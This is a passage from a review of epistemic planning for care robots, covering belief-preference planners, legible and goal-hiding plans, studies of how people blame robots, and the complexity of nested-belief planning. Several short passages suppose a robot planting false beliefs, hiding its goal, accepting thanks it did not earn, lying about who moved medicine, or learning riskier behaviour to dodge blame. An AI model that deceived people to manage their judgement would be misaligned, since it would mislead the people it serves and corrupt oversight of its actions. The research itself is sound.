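Klassen, Muise and McIlraith, in *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, do represent beliefs explicitly. Their planner has to reach its goal, and among the plans that do, it looks for the one that satisfies the most preferences, counted by weight. They define four kinds of preference about an agent i and a basic statement ℓ, all judged by what the planner itself believes:

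| Preference | Satisfied if |
| --- | --- |
| Truth | ℓ is true and i believes it |
| Misconception | ℓ is false and i believes it |
| Conscious | i believes ℓ, whether or not it is true |
| Oblivious | i does not believe that ℓ is false |

If the truth preferences for the three facts in the medicine table have equal weight, explanation scores 3 and simple concealment scores 0, so the planner selects explanation. The robot can still remove the packet if Otto is unconscious and it cannot tell him anything, whereas a strict goal that he know about it would leave the robot with no plan. Designers don't have to think of every relevant fact, because software can generate a truth preference for every person and every statement.

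Klassen and colleagues tested the planner on problems in which agents move between rooms and tell each other secrets, truthfully or not. They translated each problem into ordinary planning and gave a standard planner 30 seconds to search. The largest problem had eight agents and a goal with eight parts. Without preferences, the planner found a 7-action plan. With truth preferences, it found a 32-action plan that satisfied 60 of them, and with misconception preferences, it found a 27-action plan that satisfied 52. In both cases, at most 64 preferences could be satisfied.

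The same software can therefore spread false beliefs almost as well as true ones, and the designers' choice of preference determines which it spreads. These tests covered only beliefs about plain facts. The formalism also allows preferences about nested beliefs, such as that Alice believes that Bob believes that she did not eat his chocolate cake. But planning gets much slower as the nesting gets deeper. To avoid Otto's blame, the robot has to change what Otto believes about the robot's beliefs, which is one level deeper than these tests went.

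### Making a goal visible

A robot can influence people's beliefs by how it moves as well as by what it says. A *legible* plan lets an observer infer the robot's goal quickly. Dragan and colleagues introduced the idea for robot arms. An arm reaching for one of two objects can curve away from the other early on, which takes longer but removes the ambiguity. In a later study, they found that people who worked with such an arm thought it was easier to interpret.

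*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) extends this from arm movements to plans in general. Persiani's *Thesis Contents* lists it as a 2021 workshop paper, so the work is older than its date suggests. The paper treats legible planning as second-order theory of mind, in which the robot reasons about what the observer believes about the robot. To make the observer think that its goal is G, the robot has to evaluate its plan using the observer's model of the robot, which may be wrong.

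Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Generate up to k different plans that reach the real goal.
2. Translate each plan into the observer's model, which may lack some obstacles or some details of the robot's actions.
3. After each step of the plan, calculate how likely the observer would consider each possible goal.
4. Choose the plan that brings these probabilities closest to certainty about the real goal, on average over its steps, after subtracting a penalty of γ for each unit of the plan's cost.

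Step 3 assumes that the observer expects the robot to be efficient. For each possible goal g, let R(g) be the lowest cost of any plan for g, divided by the lowest cost of any plan for g that includes the actions the observer has seen so far. The probability of those actions, given g, is proportional to e^(R(g)/τ), where τ determines how strictly the observer expects efficiency.

Suppose Otto sees the robot carry the packet into the hall. It might be taking the packet to the kitchen or to a bag of pharmacy returns by the front door. The hall is on the way to the bag, so R = 1 for that goal. The kitchen is 8 steps away directly and 16 steps away through the hall, so R = 0.5. If Otto first considered the goals equally likely and τ = 0.25, the odds in favour of the bag are e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, so he gives it a probability of 0.88.

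Persiani and Hellström describe a robot that searches a dangerous building while a commander follows it on a map. The robot has detected obstacles that the map does not show. It takes a less efficient route over some of them, because on the most efficient route it would appear to be heading for a different room.

They evaluated the algorithm on nine standard planning domains, with ten problems in each and four possible goals per problem. The observers were simulated, and in some runs they missed up to 80% of the information about the robot's actions. With k = 200, the average results were:

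| Penalty γ | Legibility compared with the cheapest plan | Cost compared with the cheapest plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.54 times | 2.09 times |
| 0.01 | 1.16 times | 1.36 times |
| 0.1 | 1.01 times | 1.00 times |

The averages combine very different results from different domains. When the observer missed nothing and there was no penalty, plans for moving around a campus became 32% more legible, and plan cost rose by only 10%. Plans for stacking blocks became 2.4 times as legible, but plan cost rose to over six times its original level because the robot could keep raising its score by repeating loops of actions. A person watching a robot repeatedly pick up and put down the same block would probably get more confused. Persiani and Hellström leave tests with people to future work, so their results show only that the plans are more legible to an observer who reasons exactly as the algorithm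 assumes.

Legible planning can also be reversed to hide the robot's goal. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) covers both revealing and hiding the goal when planning motion for several observers at once.

Even a perfectly legible plan can draw blame, because inferring a goal is different from judging an act. Otto might see at once that the robot is emptying his cabinet and disapprove for that reason. Knowing the robot's goal helps him decide what it intended, which matters under the doctrine of double effect, but he can't infer from it what the robot knew about the medicine or what else it could have done. In the rescue example, a commander who later learned about the obstacles might understand where the robot was going and still think it was reckless to cross them.

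To meet condition (2), the robot would have to make its *beliefs* visible. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) addresses part of this problem for robots that help a user carry out a task. Such a robot has no goal of its own, so its movements show what it believes the user wants, and the amount of control it takes shows how confident it is. But the robot could not show Otto that it has read a recall notice by the way it walks to the cabinet. It would have to show him the notice or tell him about it.

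### When to speak up

A robot that reported everything it knew would soon become annoying. Dissing and Bolander therefore had the robot Pepper volunteer information only if a person had a false belief relevant to what they wanted to do. Pepper used two logical queries to decide this.

If person i says they have come for object c, the robot looks for a box x such that In(c, x) ∧ ¬B_i In(c, x), meaning that c is in x but i does not believe it is. If i reaches for box b, the robot instead looks for an object x such that ¬In(x, b) ∧ B_i In(x, b), meaning that i wrongly believes x is in b. If either query finds something, the robot tells i where the object is. The first query also covers someone who has no idea where the object is, since it requires only that they lack the true belief.

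If the care robot followed this rule after secretly removing Otto's packet, it would stay silent until he reached for the cabinet, and then tell him that his medicine was in the returns bag. He would learn that somebody had moved it, but not why. The rule would never prompt the robot to correct his beliefs about its reasons, because it defines relevance by where objects are.

Later planners define relevance more broadly, by whether a false belief affects a shared task. The robot in *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks with Explicit Reasoning* (2022) tells the human only enough facts to make her remaining false beliefs harmless, and says nothing if it expects her to notice those facts herself. It does not estimate the damage a false belief would do before deciding to correct it. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (2024) also leaves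 irrelevant false beliefs uncorrected, and plans for cases where the human asks or the robot speaks first.

Dissing and Bolander suggest epistemic planning as a more general way to decide what to tell whom. Bolander illustrates this with a post office employee who has adopted a father's goal of getting a present. She knows that he must find out where it is before he can collect it, so she tells him without being asked.

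Deciding what is relevant is harder when nobody has stated a goal. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests AI assistants on this by giving them a dense paragraph that contains one false claim and no request. The assistant is supposed to correct the claim anyway, because misinformed people may act against their own goals.

To deal with blame, the care robot could count a person's false belief as relevant if correcting it would change their verdict. It could find these beliefs by simulating Otto's judgement with and without each correction, as before. Learning about the recall would change his verdict, and so would learning that the robot had read the notice, so the robot should tell him both, preferably before it touches the packet.

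This rule differs from the goal "Otto does not disapprove" when the truth would make the robot look worse. Suppose the robot took away good medicine to free up shelf space, and Otto thanks it because he wrongly assumes the medicine was recalled. A planner with only that goal would have the robot accept his thanks. Under the rule, the robot would have to correct him, because he would disapprove if he knew the truth.

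## Whether people judge robots as the formulas predict

When the robot predicts Otto's verdict, it assumes that he judges the robot by what he thinks it believed, what it intended and what else it could have done. Psychologists have used stories to study how far people judge one another in this way, and more recently they have put robots in the same stories.

### The questions behind blame

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, describe blame as the result of a series of questions. According to their *Path Model*, a judge asks:

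1. Did something happen that violates a norm?
2. Did an agent cause it?
3. Did the agent do so intentionally?
4. If it was intentional, did the agent have reasons that justify it?
5. If it was unintentional, should the agent have prevented it, and could the agent have done so?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, there is no blame. Good reasons for an intentional act keep blame low, and bad ones raise it to the maximum.

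Malle and colleagues distinguish blame from judgements of wrongness, which concern the act and not the agent. People can call something "just wrong" without saying why, but it would sound odd to say that someone deserves blame and be unable to give a reason. This helps a robot, because anyone who blames it should be able to give reasons that the robot can then address.

The model allows blame for negligence, such as not comparing the batch numbers (question 5), whereas condition (2) of the four-condition schema leaves negligence out. The model also makes the agent's reasons decisive when an act is intentional, but the schema counts them only if the judge's standard in condition (4) includes them.

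In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the model on harms involving generative AI, such as a kidnapping faked with a cloned voice. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide the legal fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI and the person who used it. The jurors also said whether each party had helped cause the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it.

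When the model ranked one party above another, the jurors gave the higher-ranked party at least as much fault in 84% of pairs, compared with 58% if their figures were shuffled at random. When the model ranked two parties equally, the jurors gave them shares of fault within ten percentage points of each other in only 37% of pairs, compared with 27% by chance. The model is fairly good at predicting who gets more blame but poor at predicting how much. I expect formulas like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's to have the same problem, so a robot should probably use a figure like 0.40 only to compare its options.

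### Knowledge, luck and a polluted water supply

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, adapted Cushman's 2008 design for separating the effects of belief and outcome. They told 513 Americans about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot with artificial intelligence, and either knew about the pollution or did not. Either a dry season made the pollution severe and many people fell ill, or heavy rain diluted it and nobody fell ill.

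Each participant read one of the twelve versions and rated how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and wanted it. The table shows partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in the ratings that a factor explains, after excluding the variation explained by the other factors.

| Factor | Wrongness | Blame | "Jarvis knew" | "Jarvis wanted to" |
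| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jarvis knew or did not | 0.189 | 0.219 | 0.574 | 0.132 |
| People fell ill or did not | 0.018 | 0.002 (not significant) | not significant | not significant |
| Human, company or robot | 0.001 (not significant) | 0.038 | not significant | not significant |

Knowledge had by far the largest effect on blame, as the formulas predict, and it mattered for both the robot and the human. Participants also seem to have meant literally that the robot "knew". Stuart and Kneer offered them weaker descriptions, such as that Jarvis merely "had information", but participants were no more willing to use these for the robot than for the human.

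People were also more inclined to think that Jarvis wanted the pollution if he knew about it, although most still doubted it. Similarly, if Otto thinks the robot knew he needed the medicine, he may start to suspect that it wanted him to go without.

The formulas predict people's judgements less well when the outcome depends on luck. Suppose Jarvis expects a dry season with probability 0.5. If we ignore costs, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives a blameworthiness for the illnesses of 0.5 if Jarvis knows about the pollution and 0 if it does not, whatever the weather turns out to be. But participants blamed a human or company that did not know about the pollution more if people fell ill. This is *outcome bias*, the tendency to judge the same decision more harshly when it turns out badly. Stuart and Kneer did not find this bias when the human or company knew about the pollution.

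One explanation, from Alicke's (2000) *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, is that people react spontaneously to a harmful event and then interpret the evidence in a way that favours blame. *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to the Path Model, likewise argues that blame and causal reasoning may influence each other. In Stuart and Kneer's study, the outcome had no significant effect on how much knowledge participants attributed to Jarvis. If a bad outcome had made them attribute more foresight to the agent, the robot could have kept the formula and just updated the attributed beliefs. The outcome may instead have changed what participants thought Jarvis *should* have known, which Stuart and Kneer did not ask about.

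Luck had the opposite effect for the robot. Participants blamed it less when people fell ill than when nobody did, which Stuart and Kneer call the *inverse outcome effect*. When people fell ill, participants also blamed the robot less than the human or the company. The opposite effects for robots and humans partly cancel out, which helps explain why outcome appears to have no effect on blame in the table.

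The difference between the unlucky and the lucky robot was only just significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it did not (p = 0.078). Stuart and Kneer also cite a conflicting study by Hong, in which people blamed AI drivers more than human drivers for the same accidents, and the gap grew as the harm increased.

If the effect is real, it may be because people look for a responsible human once somebody has been hurt. Stuart and Kneer warn in their preprint that a robot that learned from blame could then come to prefer riskier actions, because it would get less blame for serious harm than for a near miss.

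The wording of the story also affects people's judgements. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) reports seven experiments on good and bad consequences. When the stories described the robot in mental terms, participants held it more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. When the researchers removed those terms and clarified the question about responsibility, participants attributed more intention and praise to both robots and humans for good consequences. A robot therefore can't predict these judgements by adding a fixed amount of blame for bad luck.

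### Blame for doing nothing

People also seem to judge robots differently from humans for failing to act. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments with 316 participants, in which an agent could sacrifice one person to save several. Participants expected robots to make the sacrifice more than they expected humans to, and blamed robots more for not making it. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz) reports three later studies, in which people blamed humans more for acting than for doing nothing, while the opposite was true of robots.

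Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, tested this in Japan and the United States. In their second experiment, a runaway train will kill four miners unless a repairman or a repair robot opens a chute, which will kill one other miner. They analysed the answers of 712 Japanese students and 422 Americans, who indicated blame on a slider. The averages were:

| Decision | Blame for the human | Blame for the robot |
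| --- | --- | --- |
| Opens the chute | 41.2 | 42.4 |
| Does nothing | 14.3 | 23.7 |

The difference for doing nothing was 0.36 standard deviations. It was 0.42 in Japan and 0.24 in the United States, where it was not significant on its own. Among participants who thought opening the chute was permissible, the difference was 0.53 and almost the same in both countries. In an experiment with a similar story and 503 Japanese participants, the difference was 0.30.

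In both experiments, though, people blamed the robot more for acting than for doing nothing, so the complete reversal did not recur.

If we consider only the probability of the four deaths, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives the human and the robot equal blame for doing nothing. But the formula also reduces blame when the alternative would have had a higher cost, which could produce the pattern in the table. Suppose people think that a human, but not a robot, would suffer from having killed someone. Opening the chute then has an extra cost for the human, which reduces the human's blame for doing nothing. It does not reduce anyone's blame for opening the chute, because doing nothing would have had a lower cost.

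An extra cost of 40% of N would give the observed ratio, since 14.3/23.7 is about 0.6. This figure is only fitted to the result after the fact, and Komatsu and colleagues did not measure how costly people thought the decision was. They suggest a similar explanation, that people find it easier to imagine themselves in the human's position and so to justify the human's choice.

In the United States, about 55% thought it was permissible for the robot to open the chute and 57% thought it was permissible for the human, so different moral standards for robots and humans do not explain the result there. In Japan, the figures were 51% for the robot and 40% for the human, so different standards may have contributed.

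The same difference may apply to advice. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), participants blamed robot advisers more than human ones. The estimated difference in blame was 0.56 standard deviations when the adviser recommended doing nothing and 0.26 when it recommended acting, but the evidence that the difference depended on the recommendation was inconclusive.

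Other studies found different patterns. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* summarises a drone experiment in which people blamed a human pilot more for cancelling a strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for both. PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* describes an experiment in which people blamed an AI more than a human whichever option it chose. In three studies reported in *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025), blame depended on whether the agent had violated a norm, not on whether it was a human or a machine.

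People therefore do not always blame a robot more than a human for failing to act, but they have done so often enough that the care robot should allow for it. If it reads the recall notice and leaves the packet for Nora to deal with, people may judge it more harshly than they would a human carer.

### Whether reasons help a robot

Under the Path Model, good reasons reduce blame for an intentional act. The evidence on whether this works for robots is mostly indirect.

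*Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*, by Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, reports eight experiments with 5,837 participants. People approved less of an AI doctor's decision to withdraw life support than of a human doctor's, even when the AI only recommended withdrawal. The difference disappeared when the doctor kept life support going and in cases of active euthanasia, such as removing a respirator at the patient's demand.

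Part of the difference arose because people thought the AI was less competent and harder to explain. This suggests that giving reasons might help, but the finding is about how explainable people think an AI doctor is, not what happens after it explains itself. The results for active euthanasia suggest that consent may matter too. Otto might object less if the robot asked him before taking the packet.

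Some explanations could lead people to blame a robot more. In a study by Shank and DeSanti, which Stuart and Kneer review, people attributed more mental states to a harmful AI system and blamed it more when they had information about its algorithm. The care robot should therefore tell Otto what it knew about the medicine rather than how its software works.

Malle, Magar and Scheutz, who ran the drone experiment, suggest that people may not accept from robots the justifications they accept from humans. If so, the recall would excuse Nora more than it excuses the robot. Kneer found, however, that people were about as willing to say that a robot had lied, and to blame it for lying, as they were with a human. If Otto found out that a robot had falsely told him Nora took the packet, he might therefore blame it about as much as he would a human liar.

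### Blame that goes to someone else

In the chute experiment, 25% of the Americans and 19% of the Japanese who read about the robot rejected it as a target of moral judgement, saying, for example, that it was just a robot or that its designers were responsible. Komatsu and colleagues left these people out of the averages in the table.

Many people hold machines responsible. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, a study in the United States, Japan and Germany, found that people attributed about as much responsibility to a human-robot team as to a team of two humans. But in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, only 36% of the jurors assigned any fault to the AI itself in either of the two cases.

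Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that the AI could not legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors had each given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. One moved the AI's whole share to the company. Another scaled up the other three shares in proportion. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, but lowered the company's to 30%.

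In 71 of the 97 cases where a juror had blamed the AI, at least some of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or the user. In 26 cases, the victim or the user got more blame than proportional scaling would have given them. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks a robot can't be at fault might blame Nora for relying on it, or might even blame Otto.

According to *The AI Double Standard* (2024), people judge all AIs for the actions of one. Otto may therefore distrust the care robot because of something another robot did.

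### What the robot would get wrong

If Otto believes that the robot took the packet, condition (1) holds, but the robot still can't be sure that it will be the one he blames. Whom he blames may depend on the robot's appearance and behaviour. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes earlier experiments in which people blamed a human-like robot more than a machine-like one for failing at a task, and gave more blame or credit to a robot that behaved autonomously. In dilemmas, a human-like appearance can instead reduce blame. Malle and Scheutz found that people blamed a humanoid robot about as much as a human for not making the sacrifice, but blamed mechanical-looking robots more.

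The experiments support condition (2) best, since knowledge strongly affects how much people blame robots too. But Otto may interpret a robot's motives less charitably than a human's. *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* compared explanations of the same behaviour in humans and robots. Participants found the explanations equally plausible for both in 46 of 58 comparisons, but they considered bad behaviour more intentional in robots and good behaviour more intentional in humans. A robot that expected to be judged like Nora might therefore underestimate how readily Otto would suspect it of a bad motive.

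People's judgements may also depend on how much of a mind they see in the robot. Georgiou, Flanagan and colleagues (2025) found that people attributed more moral knowledge and desire to robots with an emotional backstory. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* reports that people blame an AI more if they see a mind in it. Nguyen and colleagues found almost no such relationship, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.12, but they asked jurors about the AI systems they used every day, not the ones in the stories.

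Condition (3) has some support from a study by van der Woerdt and Haselager, also reviewed by Stuart and Kneer, in which people blamed a robot more when it seemed to fail through lack of effort than through lack of ability. The main error here would be to assume that people excuse a robot for the same reasons as a human. For example, they may accept that Nora found it too distressing to take away a patient's medicine, but not that the robot did.

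For condition (4), the robot needs to know what Otto expects of *robots*, which may differ from what he expects of human carers. It can't assume he just wants robots to do the most good. In eight experiments with 3,752 participants, *Innocence over utilitarianism* found that people judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent accident victim than for rescuing two people who had caused the accident.

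Nearly all of these results are averages over people who read a short story about a stranger's robot. *Good Robots, Bad Robots* added a smaller laboratory study in which the agents responded live, but *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in the military, notes that most of the evidence still comes from single encounters in laboratories. Otto sees the same robot every day, so after a few disagreements, his own past reactions may predict his next verdict better than any of these averages.

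## Idealised reasoners, computing costs and learned alternatives

So far, Otto has misjudged the robot only because he lacked information. People also misjudge one another because they fail to combine information they already have. Possible-worlds models cannot represent this failure because they assume *logical omniscience*, which means that an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs.

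This omniscience follows from the definition of belief. If φ and "φ implies ψ" are both true in every world Otto considers possible, then ψ is also true in all of those worlds, so he believes ψ. He also believes every theorem of logic, however long its proof, because a theorem is true in every world.

### Otto has the facts but misses the conclusion

Suppose the recall covers only batch 47. Nora has told Otto this, and also that the robot checked his packet against the notice. Otto saw the number 47 on the packet this morning, but has not made the connection and still thinks his medicine is good. When the robot takes the packet without a word, he is furious.

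A possible-worlds model predicts a milder reaction. In every world Otto considers possible, his packet is from batch 47 and batch 47 is unsafe, so the medicine is unsafe and B_Otto ¬good is true. By the same reasoning, he believes that the robot knew this. Condition (2) of the schema fails, so the robot expects him not to accuse it of knowingly causing harm.

The mistake also affects what the robot says. "Your packet is one of the recalled ones" is already true in all of Otto's worlds, so announcing it would leave the model unchanged. A planner that looks for the shortest plan will therefore omit the sentence, even though it might be all the real Otto needs to be told.

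Logicians have proposed several repairs. In 1988, Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern introduced *awareness logic*, which gives each agent a list, in each world, of the statements it is aware of. An agent *explicitly* believes φ if φ is on its list and true in every world the agent considers possible. If we leave "the medicine is unsafe" off Otto's list, he no longer explicitly believes it.

But the list can only remove beliefs. Otto also believes that his medicine is good, and the list cannot supply this belief, because it is false in every world he considers possible. We could drop axiom D and let him consider no world possible. He would then count as believing everything, and the list alone would determine his explicit beliefs. This gives the right answer, but the worlds no longer rule out any beliefs, so the designer has to decide which ones go on the list.

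Emiliano Lorini's *belief bases*, introduced in 2018, start from such a list. Each state records the basic facts and the statements each agent explicitly believes, which can include statements about other agents' beliefs. Otto's base can contain "my packet is from batch 47", "batch 47 is unsafe" and "my medicine is good", even though they cannot all be true. An agent considers a world possible if everything in its base is true there. It *implicitly* believes whatever holds in all of those worlds, so it is as omniscient as before in its implicit beliefs.

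The drawback is that an agent's explicit beliefs no longer lead to any others. This is as unrealistic as assuming that Otto draws every possible conclusion, since he would probably see the problem if he read the batch number with the notice in his hand. The robot needs a psychological theory of which inferences people make and when, and neither repair provides one. As a precaution, the robot could calculate Otto's verdict with and without the inference. If the results differ, it should tell him the conclusion.

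### Why no planner can handle every task

In 2013, Guillaume Aucher and Thomas Bolander proved that no program can determine, for every epistemic planning task, whether a plan exists. According to Bolander, the problem is undecidable even with only two agents and no actions that change basic facts.

The reason is that beliefs about beliefs can form chains of any length. A possible-worlds model can therefore store unlimited data, and actions can process it step by step, as a computer would. *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) shows this with Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle we can picture with dominoes.

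Each domino has a string of 0s and 1s on its top half and another on its bottom half, and we can use it as often as we like. The question is whether some row of dominoes spells the same string along the top as along the bottom. If one domino has 0 above 01 and another has 11 above 1, placing them in that order spells 011 on both lines, so the answer is yes. No program can answer the question for every set of dominoes.

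Achilleos turns any such puzzle into a planning task:

1. In the initial model, two paths of worlds lead away from the actual world, one for the top line and one for the bottom line.
2. For each domino, there is an action that adds its two strings to the two paths.
3. Another action ends this stage, after which no more dominoes can be added.
4. Further actions remove the last symbol from both paths if the symbols match.
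5. The goal is to remove every symbol from both paths.

A plan exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A program that could always tell whether a plan exists could also tell whether any such puzzle has a solution, which no program can do. The proof uses only actions that change no basic facts and have preconditions with at most one level of belief, so keeping individual actions simple is not enough to make the problem decidable.

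A planner can still find a plan whenever one exists by trying all plans in order of length, but if none exists, the search may never end. *To Be Announced* (2020) traces the undecidability to the unlimited repetition of actions. A care robot that considers only plans of up to ten actions will therefore always get an answer, though the search may take a long time.

### Restrictions that make planning possible

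Planning becomes decidable if the preconditions of actions mention only basic facts, such as whether the cabinet is open. If actions also leave all basic facts unchanged, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so a planner needs only moderate memory but may need a great deal of time. Bolander reports that the problem is only NP-complete for some kinds of action, such as public and private announcements. But the care robot has to move a packet, which changes a basic fact. Bolander's bound for that case grows with the depth of the goal, and for a goal with three levels of belief it is a tower of four exponentials. This is a worst-case upper limit, so ordinary tasks may be far easier.

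In *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)*, Burigana, Felli and colleagues (2023) restrict the agents' knowledge instead of the actions. They add the commutativity axiom, K_a K_b φ → K_b K_a φ, to S5 and prove that this makes planning decidable. This would be a serious restriction for the care robot. Suppose it sees Otto read its note about the recall, but he doesn't notice the robot. The robot then knows that he knows about the recall. The axiom implies that he also knows that the robot knows about it, but he doesn't. S5 also rules out false beliefs, and Otto's false belief is the source of the problem.

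A limit on the depth of nested beliefs suits the robot better. *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (2024) limits how many levels of belief the planner itself reasons about. Its method simplifies a model by ignoring differences that only appear in beliefs nested more deeply than that limit.

If the depth of nesting is fixed, designers can also use ordinary planning software. In a 2022 paper on teaching planners about nested belief, Christian Muise and colleagues replaced each nested belief, such as "Otto believes that the robot believes the medicine is good", with a single fact that is either true or false, and added rules to keep these facts consistent with one another. *EnactToM* uses a similar translation and adds actions by which one agent tells another what it knows.

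The number of items grows quickly with depth. With five agents and 100 basic facts, each of which can be true or false, there are 200 statements about the facts themselves, 1,000 about what someone believes about them, 5,000 with two levels of belief and 25,000 with three. This approach also has trouble with beliefs of the form "either Nora or the robot took it", which are common among people who suspect someone, so designers have to add a separate fact for each one.

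### How much depth a verdict needs

The schema for a predicted verdict was B_robot B_judge (did ∧ B_robot harm ∧ otherwise ∧ breach). Condition (2) has three levels of belief, because the robot believes that the judge believes that the robot believed harm would follow. The other conditions have two. The planner's model already represents what the robot believes, so it can omit the outermost operator, which reduces condition (2) to two levels.

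Some excuses add another level. Otto may forgive the robot for taking the packet without a word if he thinks it believed that he already knew about the recall. The robot then has to believe that Otto believes that it believed that he knew, which makes four levels, counting knowledge. Battigalli and Dufwenberg's guilt from blame also needed beliefs up to the fourth order. Few everyday verdicts seem to need more, so the undecidability proof probably doesn't make blame much harder to predict.

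Common belief, which has no fixed depth, takes more computation to check. *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* (2024) describes planners that work out people's beliefs from what those people have seen. Checking what every member of a group believes takes polynomial time, but checking common belief takes exponential time in the worst case. The robot can predict blame without checking common belief, but it can't do the same for shame if it uses Adam and Longin's definition, which requires mutual belief about a standard.

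Even at a modest depth, planning times are hard to predict. *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* (2025) guides the search with estimates from a neural network. Two problems from the same family both had ten-action solutions, but one search method examined 15 states for the first and 3,096 for the second, and the second search took about 400 times as long. The same method examined 15,826 states to find a 13-action plan, and on a related problem every method tested ran out of time. The care robot should have less trouble because it only has to choose among a few short plans, provided someone has given it a model to plan with.

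### Learning the model from data

In the examples above, the worlds, probabilities and costs were given. Vaishak Belle argues that this is the main gap in logical approaches to machine ethics, which define exactly what follows from a model of agents, beliefs and actions, but not how to obtain the model. Most machine learning acquires models from data but mainly uses them for single classifications. Belle therefore wants to combine these logics with probabilistic models that a machine can learn from data and query quickly.

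*Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility* (Hammond and Belle, 2018) applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula for blameworthiness using a learned circuit that represents how likely each combination of circumstances, decisions and outcomes is. The designer can add logical rules, and the circuit then gives a probability of zero to any combination that breaks them. Looking up a probability takes time proportional to the circuit's size. Calculating blame still takes exponential time in the worst case, because the formula adds up many combinations, but the rules eliminate most of them. In one experiment, only 180 of about 8.4 million combinations remained.

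That experiment used a survey about a runaway train. The main track and the side track each held one of six possible victims, such as a stranger, a crowd of 100 or the participant's best friend, which gave 30 arrangements. Participants could do nothing, flip a switch that worked with probability 0.6, push whoever was on the side track in front of the train, or sacrifice themselves. In all 30 arrangements, the learned model assigned the highest probability to the choice that most participants had made.

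The blame scores also seem sensible. Suppose someone flips the switch to save five people when one person is on the side track. Compared with doing nothing, their degree of blameworthiness for the five deaths is 0, because flipping the switch only made those deaths less likely. Their overall degree is 0.307, because they could have saved the five for certain by sacrificing themselves. It would be 0.4 if the calculation didn't account for what they would lose by doing so.

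These results do not show that the system can predict blame. The survey asked people what they would do, not whom they would blame, and Hammond and Belle checked the scores only against their own expectations. Their method for learning values is also open to doubt, because it assumes that people choose an option more often if they expect more from it. Among over 1,000 players of a management game, how often players used a strategy had no obvious relation to their reported happiness with the result. Hammond and Belle suggest that players may not have discovered which strategies worked, or may have misreported them. Otto might keep his medicine in an unlocked cabinet out of habit, and a robot that learned from this could wrongly conclude that he doesn't care about privacy.

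The learned model also does not represent beliefs about beliefs. To predict Otto's verdict, the robot would need a second model, containing the probabilities that Otto thinks the robot assigned. It could not learn this model in the same way, because the method requires complete records and nobody can record what Otto thinks.

A language model can also write the symbolic model for each situation. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) describe a scene, such as a maze in which it takes two keys to open a door, to a language model that handles text and images. The language model writes down the rules, the possible goals and what each agent can see. A separate program then uses probability theory to infer an agent's goals and beliefs from its movements. The results matched human judgements better than those of much larger models that answered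 directly. The match was worse when the language model also did the inference. However, the scenes were simple grids, and a kitchen would be much harder to describe.

### Language models and nested belief

A robot could also skip the symbolic model and ask a language model what Otto will think. The usual tests don't clearly show whether this works, because many questions that mention several levels of belief don't require reasoning about them. Suppose Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all see someone move a cake, and each knows that the others saw it. A language model can then answer where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is by giving the cake's actual location.

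*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked how often this happens. In Hi-ToM, a widely used test, only 2.5% of the four-level questions had a separate event behind each level. The paper then introduced 1,000 questions that all met this standard and tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on them. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers. The first row covers all 1,000 questions, and the others cover the 500 about stories in prose.

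| Method | 1 level | 2 levels | 3 levels | 4 levels | 5 levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| Prompt to reason step by step | 90.3 | 62.0 | 49.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
| Language model with a solver | 91.8 | 67.0 | 72.8 | 70.3 | 81.0 |

In the last row, the language model only lists each event, who saw it, and who knew that they saw it. A short conventional program, the solver, then works out the answer. When You and colleagues turned on the models' extended reasoning, the solver still raised accuracy at four levels from 60.5% to 83.2%.

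For the care robot, the second column matters most, because "What does Otto think the robot believed?" has two levels. At that depth, the solver beat step-by-step prompting by only five points and did slightly worse than another prompting method. Its large gains came at depths the robot will rarely need. Given correct lists of events for a smaller set of 90 questions, the solver improved from 73.1% to 100% accuracy, so its remaining errors came from misreading the story.

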